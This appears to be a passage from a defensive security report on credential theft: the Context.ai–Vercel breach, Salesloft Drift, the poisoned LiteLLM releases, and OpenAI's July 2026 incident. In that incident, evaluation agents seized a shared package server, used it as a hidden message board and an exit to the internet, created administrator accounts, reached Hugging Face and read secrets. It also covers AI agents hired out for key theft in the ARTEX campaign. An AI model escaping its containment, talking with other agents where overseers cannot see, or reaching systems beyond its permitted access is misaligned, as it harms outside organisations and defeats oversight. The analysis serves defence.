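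How the attacker got from the stolen OAuth token into Vercel is still unexplained. The token lets its holder call Google's services, but it is not a login to Vercel. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests the attacker may have used single sign-on, passwords found in email or files, or another connected tool. An emailed sign-in link, as in the Composio breach, could also explain the access.

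Vercel has never said how many customers the attack affected. It first reported a "limited subset", then found a few more accounts after a wider review. According to CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems*, that review covered nearly a petabyte of logs. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said attackers were also spreading malware to collect keys to Vercel accounts and using them to quickly list customers' readable variables. Context.ai was probably one of several ways to reach the same weakness.

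### The malware on a Context.ai computer

Context.ai did not explain in its April statement how the attacker got into its AWS systems. The most likely explanation comes from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*. Hudson Rock sells intelligence about malware that steals saved passwords and login sessions. Its records show that one such program, Lumma Stealer, infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, a common source of this malware.

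Hudson Rock calls it "highly probable" that the attacker got in this way, because this is the only such infection it has on record for Context.ai and it happened a month before the break-in. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but the stolen logins Hudson Rock lists are for Google Workspace and three developer services, not AWS, so at least one step between those logins and AWS is unexplained.

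Hudson Rock also suggests that the infection helped the attacker get into Vercel, because the Context.ai employee belonged to a Vercel team called "context-inc", presumably Context.ai's customer account. Vercel and Context.ai instead say the attacker got in through the Vercel employee's Google account.

Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin as one of its sources, although the statement of 19 April does not mention malware. On 21 April, Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* noted that Context.ai had updated its advisory but still had not explained how the attackers first gained access.

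### Variables that nobody can read back

Vercel let customers mark environment variables as "sensitive". In April it said it had no evidence that the attacker had accessed any variables marked this way (The Hacker News, 2026). The latest version of Vercel's bulletin omits that statement but still describes only non-sensitive variables as compromised. Vercel's investigators checked its logs of variable reads, so the finding has some basis, but outsiders can't verify it.

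Rauch said Vercel encrypted all its customers' variables, so encryption in storage does not explain the difference. Trend Micro describes the non-sensitive variables as unencrypted, but Vercel's statement that the attacker decrypted them fits better with Rauch's account. Vercel's systems would decrypt a non-sensitive variable for anyone with the right access, which the attacker had obtained.

The owner of a sensitive variable could replace its value but never view it again, and Vercel decrypted it only for the customer's program. This write-only storage is useful for credentials that can't be hashed, such as the shop's Stripe key, which the shop's program has to send to Stripe. The program can still recover the key, but the easiest way for a person to read it is gone.

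The shop's program can still read the key, so someone who could deploy new code to the shop's project could make the program send the key elsewhere. This is one reason Vercel advised customers to look for unexpected deployments. Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables* says the platform removes write-only values from build logs only if they are at least 32 characters long.

At the time of the breach, developers had to turn on the sensitive setting separately for each variable. Vercel announced on 20 April that the setting would be on by default for new variables. It has since replaced the setting with a choice between "Config", which stays readable, and "Secret", which is write-only.

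Asking developers to choose is better than relying on them to find an optional setting. But Vercel also retired a policy that let a team require write-only storage for all its production variables. The new optional policy requires a secret to have different values in production and testing. That limits what someone can do with a stolen test key, but it doesn't stop a hurried developer from saving the production Stripe key as Config.

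### The Salesloft Drift theft

A similar theft in August 2025 affected many more organisations. Many companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of these records. Google's threat intelligence group, where Larsen and Lin work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

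The attacker then searched the records for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords. The records included support cases, where people sometimes paste passwords. A company that had never used Drift could therefore lose a key that an employee had sent to a supplier that used it.

Salesloft initially said the campaign affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them to read mail in a very small number of Workspace accounts. Google then told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially compromised. Context.ai also underestimated the extent of its breach at first, and notified one customer. After a break-in at a token store, it is safer to assume that the attacker has copied every token unless there is good evidence otherwise.

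| | Context.ai, 2026 | Salesloft Drift, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who made the connection | An employee of a company that was not a customer | Salesloft's customers |
| What the tokens gave access to | A Google Workspace account, with "Allow All" permissions | Salesforce records and connected mailboxes |
| When the attacker used them | Exact dates not published | 8 August to at least 18 August for Salesforce; 9 August for email |
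| When they stopped working | Not published | 20 August for Salesforce; around 28 August for email |
| How the theft came to light | Context.ai learned of it partly from Vercel | Google's report does not say |

Field Effect, a security company, dates Salesloft's confirmation of the breach to 19 August, eleven days after the first known use of the tokens.

Token theft is hard to notice because a thief with a valid token doesn't need to sign in. Trend Micro notes that these tokens also keep working after the user changes their password. The Drift attacker still left traces. Some requests came through Tor, which hides a user's location, and some carried unusual software names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". The attacker deleted the query jobs but not the logs, so companies could later search them for signs of the theft. Accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would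 have blocked the requests from Tor, but not any sent from inside Drift.

According to Trend Micro, a Vercel customer named Andrey Zagoruiko reported that OpenAI had sent an alert about a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach. Zagoruiko said the key had never existed outside Vercel, so the alert may have been an early sign of the breach. This is a single public report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the breach by then. But it suggests that customers should take such alerts seriously, since the company that issued a key may find a leaked copy before the company that stored it notices the theft.

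### Limits on which applications may connect

Context.ai said Vercel's settings appeared to have let the employee grant these broad permissions. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reported that each company put at least some of the blame on the other. Both were partly right, because the token was stolen from Context.ai and Vercel apparently had no effective check on the grant that created it.

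Google Workspace administrators can see and control which outside applications have access to their organisation's accounts. If Vercel had required an administrator to approve new applications, the administrator could have refused the employee's sign-up, or allowed it only with a personal account that held no company data.

Trend Micro recommends treating every connected application as a supplier, reviewing it before approval and checking it regularly afterwards. This is sensible, but an administrator who receives dozens of requests a week for new AI tools may start approving them as readily as Claude Code's users approved shell commands. Allowing only a short list of approved tools would need less attention but would annoy staff who want to try new ones.

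Requiring approval wouldn't have helped much with Drift, because its customers had connected it for a legitimate purpose and many would probably have approved it after a review. Reviewers therefore also need to consider what an attacker could do with an application's tokens if its maker were breached. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told The Hacker News that AI platforms often hold broad permissions at young companies without mature security programmes. He added that none of the attack on Vercel required a new AI technique.

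### Narrow scopes, expiry and revocation

The Drift Email tokens gave access only to mailboxes that customers had connected, and Google says the attacker could not have reached other accounts on a customer's Workspace domain. "Allow All" gave much broader access to the Vercel employee's account, though broad access is hard to avoid when an agent is supposed to work across a person's mail, files and calendar. As a compromise, the agent can request each permission when a task first needs it, so that someone who only wants a spreadsheet never grants access to their email.

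Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session timeouts, which limit how long a stolen session lasts. But the Drift attacker had also stolen refresh tokens, so those have to expire too, which means users have to sign in again periodically. A daily sign-in would be inconvenient for users whose agents work overnight.

Cancelling grants that nobody has used for a month would be less disruptive. It would not have protected Drift's regular users, but it might have removed the Vercel employee's grant if the employee had tried the Office Suite once and forgotten about it. Neither company has said whether that happened.

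When an intruder steals tokens from an application's maker, the service that issued them can revoke them all. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift's Salesforce connection. Customers didn't have to act or even know about the breach. Context.ai could have asked Google to do the same in March 2026, without waiting for proof that the intruder had copied any tokens. Closing the servers that held the tokens did not disable any copies. Revocation might still have come too late to protect Vercel, and the Composio breach showed that some tokens are hard to revoke.

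Cancelling the Google token also did not disable the keys the attacker had already read at Vercel. The shop would have had to replace its Stripe key at Stripe and its database password at the database, and it could start only once it knew about the breach. Vercel warned that deleting a project or an account would not cancel the credentials in it. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a customer with 50 projects might have had up to 1,500 to check.

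Several organisations therefore have to revoke credentials in turn, because each can cancel only those it issued. Someone also has to tell the next organisation that it has credentials to cancel. A company can prepare by recording which service issued each key and who can replace it.

### Context.ai's sandbox proxy

In June 2026 Context.ai described how its current platform keeps credentials away from agents. According to *Agents with zero credentials* (2026), an agent's sandbox receives a single key at the start of a session. The key works only for that task's approved actions and expires when the session ends. A companion post, *Giving an agent its own computer* (2026), explains that the sandbox can connect only to a proxy, not directly to the internet or to other sandboxes.

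Like Docker's proxy, this proxy adds the real credential after a request leaves the sandbox. It first checks the task key and checks that the policy allows the requested action, then takes the user's OAuth token or the model provider's key from an encrypted store. The outside service still applies the user's permissions.

This defends well against a hijacked agent. The task key is the only secret in the sandbox, and it grants less access than Docker's placeholder, which allows everything the real credential does. If the refund agent's task key covered only the order a customer had complained about, an injected instruction to export the customer list would fail.

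Context.ai's claim that an attack of this kind "does not need to be detected to fail" holds only if the task doesn't require the access the attacker wants. If a task involves reading the customer list and emailing a summary to a manager, for example, an injected instruction might change the recipient, and each action could still be within the permissions granted.

The proxy also addresses a different problem from the one Context.ai had in March. The intruder was in Context.ai's AWS environment and probably took tokens that the company was storing for users. The company hasn't suggested that the intruder came through an agent's sandbox. Arcade, another vendor, reasons that because the stolen tokens were usable, either they weren't encrypted or the attacker could also reach the decryption key.

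The new design still puts users' tokens, model providers' keys and customers' other secrets in one encrypted store, which the proxy can read. The proxy also checks policy and controls the sandbox's outbound traffic. An attacker who took over the proxy could read the credentials and ignore both the policy checks and the traffic controls. Context.ai argues that a single exit is easier to defend and monitor, which is true as long as the attacker is inside the sandbox. Context.ai also lets customers route the proxy's traffic through their own egress proxy. That second proxy could keep filtering traffic after an attacker took over the first, but it wouldn't stop requests to destinations it already allows.

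The move away from a shared token store probably does more to prevent another breach like the one in March. Context.ai's *Trust Center* says the whole platform runs in each customer's own cloud, with encryption keys the customer manages. It also says Context.ai has no access to the platform. Breaking into Context.ai's servers should therefore no longer expose every customer's tokens. Someone who took over one customer's proxy could still reach the accounts that customer's staff had connected. Context.ai also supplies software updates, so a malicious update could affect many customers, although each decides when to install it.

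A credential store can also limit how much an attacker gets at the moment of a takeover. agentgateway (2026), a proxy for agent traffic, encrypts each stored credential with its own data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key. If a separate service holds the master key, the proxy must have that service decrypt the data key before it can read the credential. The proxy still has to decrypt the token it is sending to GitHub, but the other credentials stay encrypted. An attacker who keeps control of the proxy can request their data keys too, but the separate service can log the requests, limit their rate, and reject them once someone notices the attack.

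## LiteLLM and other model gateways as stores of keys

LiteLLM, the target of the March 2026 attack that Hartman cites, is an open-source model gateway, a server that forwards requests to several AI providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Because a model gateway holds the keys for these providers, it is in effect a credential broker for one kind of key.

### Why teams use a gateway

Suppose the shop now runs a website chatbot and a tool that writes product descriptions, as well as the refund agent. Without a gateway, each application needs its own copy of a provider's key, and switching providers means changing the code. A gateway lets all three applications send their requests to one address in one format. It attaches the provider's key, forwards the request and records the cost.

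The applications identify themselves to the gateway with virtual keys. GitGuardian's *LiteLLM API Key* explains that each virtual key can have its own budget, rate limit and choice of models. A thief who steals the chatbot's virtual key can spend only the chatbot's budget, and the shop can cancel that key without interrupting the refund agent. METR had no way to set a spending limit on the provider key it lost, but a gateway could have set one on a virtual key.

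These limits depend on how the gateway applies them. Before v1.94.0, LiteLLM ignored a user's personal budget whenever that user called through a team's key. It now applies both the personal and team budgets by default.

A gateway can cap and log only the requests that pass through it, and it must hold a provider's key itself to keep that key away from applications. Its benefits therefore depend on concentrating traffic and keys in one place, which attracts thieves. Microsoft (2026) notes that a LiteLLM server may hold provider keys, database logins and the master key that administers the gateway. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, provider keys in the configuration are stored in plain text. Those in the database are encrypted, but the key that decrypts them is on the same server.

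A gateway's logs can become another store of keys. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that a custom guardrail, a check that a team adds to its traffic, could cause the gateway to log request headers containing readable API keys. Administrators could see the keys in the spending logs, and anyone with access to a connected monitoring system could see them there.

### The poisoned releases of March 2026

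Many programmers install LiteLLM from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The maintainers' *Security Update* on the attack says that a malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared there at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and that version 1.82.8 followed soon after. The two were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its build process. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that on 19 March attackers changed the version labels in the repository for Trivy's GitHub add-on, so that projects requesting a familiar version received one that stole credentials. The attackers apparently used stolen credentials to upload the backdoored LiteLLM packages straight to PyPI. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub remained clean, so reading it would not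 have revealed the attack.

The malicious code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, then sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. Willison listed many of the files it targeted, including cryptocurrency wallets and the file that holds a user's login token for a secrets vault. The code could therefore have stolen access to the vault even from a programmer who kept every key there.

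In version 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program had nothing to do with LiteLLM. This led to its discovery, because the malware started a second Python process, which triggered the malware again, and so on until a programmer's computer ran out of memory. Snyk calls this an unintended side effect. Without it, the packages might have stayed up for much longer.

The malware did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, because that image specified exact versions of the packages it needed. Some other people could have installed the malware through a tool that depended on LiteLLM, without choosing LiteLLM themselves.

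The maintainers don't name any victims in their account. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock later examined a 153 GB archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. This suggests the theft was extensive, but a company's domain could be in the archive because of a supplier's files, for example, so the count doesn't establish that each company was harmed.

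### The signed release of October 2026

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes signed Docker images and a rule that only one account could publish, from one laptop in the office. On 21 October, this process built, signed and published a malicious release, version 1.107.0.

LiteLLM at first suspected that the attacker had found GitHub tokens in log files, but an investigation replaced this explanation two days later. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the investigation. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM had put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the company's experimental agent platform. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

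On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the platform and extract a GitHub token. The platform needed the token to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository. A token that could only propose changes would have been enough for the platform and much less useful to the attacker.

The attacker used the owner's access to run build jobs that stole tokens from two engineers. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule to deliver fixes daily, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

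According to IT-Administrator, the owner's token let the attacker turn off branch protection and also led to the two tokens that satisfied the approval rule. That rule was meant to involve two people, but GitHub could check only for two accounts. The controls were therefore less independent than LiteLLM suggested when it wrote, during the investigation, that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

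The package was on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes, and The Vanguard USA reports about 49,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, since automated builds can download a package repeatedly. This time, the official Docker images with general labels such as "latest" were also malicious.

The October malware also tried to read provider keys from the databases of LiteLLM gateways. Help Net Security reports that about four and a half hours after the first data left victims' systems, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys to see which AI models the keys gave access to. Replacing the keys the next morning would have been too late to prevent this.

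### Pinned versions, signatures and late updates

Pinning means specifying the exact version of a package to install, preferably with a hash of its contents. A project pinned to an earlier version would have avoided all three malicious releases, while one that always took the newest version could have installed them automatically.

Checking signatures would not have caught the malicious images in October, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed them. A signature can confirm which pipeline produced a release, but not that its owner controlled the pipeline. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key. That removes a key someone might steal, but an attacker who controlled the pipeline could probably still make it sign malicious images.

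Comparing the package with the public source would have been a better check, since the official source for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware. LiteLLM compared its older releases with their source after the March attack, but few customers will do this for every update. Waiting a few days before installing a new version is easier. All three malicious releases were gone within three hours, so a short delay would have been enough, but waiting works only because other people install first and notice the problem.

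Delaying an update is risky when it fixes a security flaw. After the March attack, the maintainers suggested pinning to version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to a later release once they had verified it. A later *Security Update* from LiteLLM disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in the code that checks API keys. A team that had pinned version 1.82.6 and forgotten about it was safe from the poisoned packages but was running a gateway with a publicly known flaw. The shop should therefore delay routine updates but install urgent security fixes quickly, which requires someone to read the announcements.

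LiteLLM plans to give fixes for the most severe flaws to organisations through a private registry before publishing them. It reasons that attackers can use AI agents to work out how to exploit a flaw from its public fix.

### Breaches of a running gateway

A poisoned package attacks any machine that installs it, including a laptop that has never run a gateway. An attacker can also break into a gateway that runs the genuine package, through a weak password or a flaw in the server.

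Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that in February 2026 the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Of these key stores, 294, or 9.6%, accepted the default master key.

ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two flaws that Check Point, another security company, found in the gateway. One let any user, even with read-only access, reach the administrative functions. The other let any user make the gateway send a request, with the provider's key attached, to a server the user chose. LiteLLM has fixed both flaws. Docker's proxy avoids the second by adding keys only to requests for listed domains.

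An attacker who takes over the gateway can do more than run up a bill, because the model's replies also pass through it. The refund agent's next call to Stripe depends on the reply it receives, so an attacker who could alter replies could insert an instruction to refund an order without using a prompt injection or the Stripe key. A model that resists prompt injection would not help, since the attacker would change the output after the model produced it. Stripe's own approval rule would still hold the refund until a reviewer had seen it.

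### The ARTEX key thefts

In November 2026, Amazon reported that attackers had automated the search for exposed gateways. They used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that companies commission to find their weaknesses. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* dates ARTEX's release to late July 2026. Reports of its criminal use had appeared by early October.

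Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* says the campaign began on 3 October and that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. The attackers' agents sent model requests to Amazon decoy servers that imitated services for reaching language models. An agent's request to a model contains the instructions and results the agent is working from, so Amazon received records of the operation.

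The agents looked for AI applications on the public internet, extracted any API keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The attackers then used the pool to pay for the model requests in further searches. Stolen keys are unusually convenient because an attacker can use them directly in the next attack without first selling anything.

The operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order and to favour companies' live systems over personal projects. The records included hundreds of targets, among them gateways such as LiteLLM and tools such as Dify for building AI applications.

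Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that the attackers got in through default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration files and known flaws, among other routes. One of the flaws, in an application builder called Langflow, had been on the US government's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities since May 2025. The agents also searched public code repositories and software packages for keys published by mistake. None of these methods is new, but agents can try them against far more servers than a person could, so they are now more likely to probe a forgotten test server.

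Amazon cautioned that the attackers may not have breached every target in the records and that it could not verify every result the agents had noted. The list is therefore better evidence of what the attackers were looking for than of how many gateways they entered. Amazon attributed the campaigns, with moderate confidence, to several groups linked to China.

### Which controls survive the loss of the gateway

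The table separates the limits that the gateway enforces from those that the AI provider enforces. METR found that providers differ in which limits they offer.

| Control | Before a breach | Once an attacker controls the gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No public administration page | Keeps strangers away from default passwords and many flaws | Does not protect the stored keys |
| Pinned and verified releases | Prevent automatic installation of a poisoned version | No effect on the attacker already inside |
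| A virtual key for each application | Limits what a thief gets from one application | Fails, because the attacker has the providers' keys |
| Spending caps in the gateway | Limit the cost of a stolen virtual key | Fail, because the attacker can change or bypass them |
| Spending caps at the provider | Limit the total bill | Still work |
| Address limits at the provider | Make a copied key useless elsewhere | Still block use elsewhere, but not requests through the gateway |

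Suppose the shop gives each of its three applications a budget of $10 a day in the gateway and sets a cap of $50 a day with the provider. Someone who steals one virtual key can spend $10 a day, and someone who takes over the gateway can spend $50. Without the provider's cap, an attacker who spent as quickly as METR's did could cost the shop about $29,000 a day. An attacker who uses up a low cap also stops the refund agent, but the shop can recover from that more easily than from a large bill.

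Limiting the addresses from which a key can be used would have helped against the ARTEX campaign, whose attackers collected keys to use elsewhere. Columbus Post describes a case at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, where a stolen token had no address or rate limits. Investigators saw about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any had succeeded.

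Hartman's decoy keys should also work well in a gateway. The ARTEX agents tested the keys they found, so a decoy in the gateway's database could have alerted its owner quickly. The alert has to come from the service where the decoy is tried, because an attacker who controls the gateway can disable the gateway's own alerts.

After a breach, the shop should disconnect the gateway before it replaces any keys. Microsoft describes attackers intercepting provider credentials as administrators enter them, so a new key typed into a compromised gateway would go straight to the attacker. The shop also needs to check the other systems the gateway could reach. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* notes that attackers queried LiteLLM's running process for its master key, so searching the files on disk may not reveal everything they took.

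## The shared package proxy in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents compromised a server that supplied them with software packages during tests. Such a server is a less obvious target than a model gateway, which holds valuable keys. The agents used it to reach the internet and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put the agents in separate containers and blocked their direct connections to the internet, but both measures depended on the package server.

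Most of what is public about the defences comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also studied the incident at OpenAI's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The early warnings, the first repair and the eventual detection fall outside those dates, so we depend on OpenAI's own account of them.

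### How agents got their software

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the most a model can do, OpenAI runs the test without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. Containment therefore depended more on the test environment. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test in preliminary experiments, using the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding agent. This setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level.

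Each run had its own container, with tools such as a command line and Python. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, so an agent that took over its container should still have faced the network limits. Some tasks had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a central cache.

Programming tasks often need extra packages. OpenAI didn't want containers to contact public registries such as PyPI, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Containers requested packages from Artifactory, which had internet access to download them. OpenAI expected this to reduce outside connections and make installation more reliable. An internal package server is also a convenient place to hold back new releases, which would have kept out the poisoned versions of LiteLLM.

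### One credential for many workloads

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design. OpenAI says it supplied the credential so that agents could install packages, but doesn't explain why it didn't issue a separate one for each run. The likely reason is convenience, since test runs start and stop constantly and a login for downloading packages hardly seems worth stealing.

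OpenAI's timeline calls this login a "reader" credential, but agents could also use it to write files to the server without exploiting a flaw. Their first message board was made of these files. Under least privilege, the credential would have allowed only downloads, and the agents would have had to find a flaw before they could leave each other notes there.

Sharing the credential also made the agents harder to tell apart. OpenAI says the risks its controls addressed included poor visibility into which model did what on the network. But if many runs use one login, the account name in a log entry doesn't identify the run. Responders also can't cancel the login for one misbehaving agent without cutting off the others. The shop would have the same problems if its refund agent and its chatbot used one database password.

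A credential broker could have given each run its own short-lived login, which would have helped responders trace and stop particular agents. But it wouldn't have reduced what the server itself could do, which was the larger problem.

### Package source, network exit and message board

The containers could connect to Artifactory, and Artifactory could connect to the internet. An agent that could make Artifactory send requests for it therefore didn't need its own internet access.

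On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet, but the containers' outbound network controls blocked it. Up to that point, defence in depth had worked as it should, with the second layer holding after the first failed. The agent then got out through Artifactory. Cowork's filter had a similar weakness, since it let files leave through an approved domain.

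The separation between agents failed at the same server. OpenAI intended most agents to work alone, but agents in different containers could read from and write to this server. On 12 May, one agent left a note asking for a missing file, and others later found the note and began to reply. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used this message board between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the METR findings that Willison quotes.

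The message board greatly weakened the containers as a defence because it let agents build on each other's discoveries. Without it, each of the 1,200 agents would have had to find its own way out, and whatever it learned would have been lost when its run ended. The board outlasted individual runs, so stopping one agent did not remove what it had contributed.

Artifactory also stored the images used to start the systems that agents were supposed to attack in the evaluation. Agents replaced one trusted image in its cache with their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. Because Artifactory managed its own user accounts, an agent with administrator access could create more administrators. Responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

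Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several controls fail together. OpenAI's containers, network limits and separation of runs were nominally separate controls, but none of them could prevent the harm once agents controlled a server that every container could use.

### The warning of 27 June

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble on several occasions before they understood the whole.

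| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym but let the run continue |
| 5 July | The package server had failed, and agents had administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
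| 19 July | Unusual activity involving Artifactory's accounts | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and began a wider investigation |

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan that checks which services on a network respond. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get further into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

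OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Scanning a network may have looked normal for a test that asks agents to attack software. Stopping a run also has an immediate downside, while the danger must have seemed hypothetical. But agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory only the day before, and they kept using it for another week. Stopping the run and examining the server might have revealed their access.

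Much like a Claude Code user facing an approval prompt, the on-call staff had to judge unfamiliar activity, and work continued unless they objected. A monitor and a responder are therefore only partly separate layers, because the protection fails if the monitor misses the activity or the responder misjudges the alert.

### The outage and the first repair

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed the server. During the recovery, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that agents had taken over the server. People also discovered the poisoned LiteLLM package through a crash that served no purpose for the attacker.

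OpenAI took the proxy server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. Over 5 and 6 July, it also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests the next day.

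These repairs had some effect. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But agents reached the internet through it again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the server came online. Later that day they set up another message board. Removing the shared credential did not prevent this because they no longer needed to log in.

The repair closed particular routes through Artifactory but did not change the design. The server still had internet access, containers could still send it requests, and agents could still leave information on it. Any other flaw that let an agent misuse those connections would have the same result. Willison points out that the notes for one later Artifactory release list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

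The agents also had ample opportunity to look for another flaw. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. Clearing the old messages also did not undo the models' training. The agents that set up the second board came from a model that had trained while the first board and its internet access were available.

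OpenAI could have loaded approved packages onto the server in advance and then cut off its internet access. Giving each run a separate read-only copy would also have removed the message board. Together, these changes would have made a flaw in Artifactory far less useful to an agent. However, some tasks would have failed because an unusual package was missing, and the extra copies would have taken work to maintain.

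In *What Happened*, the blogger thezvi calls the decision to let the models continue after the rebuild "utterly insane". The language is strong, but restarting so soon was hard to justify given what OpenAI's staff collectively knew. Some had seen the message board and the internet access in May, others had connected the board to ExploitGym in June, and by 5 July responders knew that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July incident had not grasped how important communication between agents was. They therefore treated a containment failure largely as a fault in one server.

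### Detection on 19 July

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came eleven and a half days after they regained internet access on 8 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, and nobody initially connected it with Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the connection emerged when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already done so because of the attack.

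Responders also acted slowly on the alert compared with the agents. The monitoring tool raised it at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI kept credentials for its cloud systems.

Those secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to interfere with the monitoring. But an attacker who got into this one store could obtain credentials for both systems that OpenAI was protecting and the tool meant to detect attacks on them. Keeping the monitoring credentials elsewhere would have made detection less dependent on the environment being monitored.

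OpenAI later widened its review of its models' past activity. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The monitoring in use before July had evidently missed a lot of this activity, or had raised alerts that nobody followed up.

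### Independence in prevention, detection and mitigation

OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. For internet access, a network filter would be prevention, a monitor for unexpected connections would be detection, and a way to shut the agents down would be mitigation. OpenAI also warns that attackers may target the controls themselves, and that companies have to keep testing their controls because an unrelated change can disable one without anyone noticing.

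OpenAI's further claim that agents facing independent controls "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite" is too optimistic, because the agents in this incident overcame obstacles one at a time over several weeks and kept notes. Independent barriers slow such an attack, but the delay helps only if someone notices the attack and stops it. On 27 June OpenAI noticed the attack but did not stop it, so ten more barriers might only have delayed the same outcome.

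Independence also has to extend to the people who respond to alerts. If the same on-call team judges every alert and tends to assume that strange behaviour is part of the test, it may dismiss alerts from three different monitors for the same reason. A rule that automatically pauses the work would be a more independent safeguard than asking that team again.

### OpenAI's rebuilding plan

On 20 July OpenAI blocked access to Artifactory from the affected environment, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment. This ended the dependence on Artifactory, which the repairs two weeks earlier had not done. OpenAI also required every workload to run in a small virtual machine and at first denied all outbound connections.

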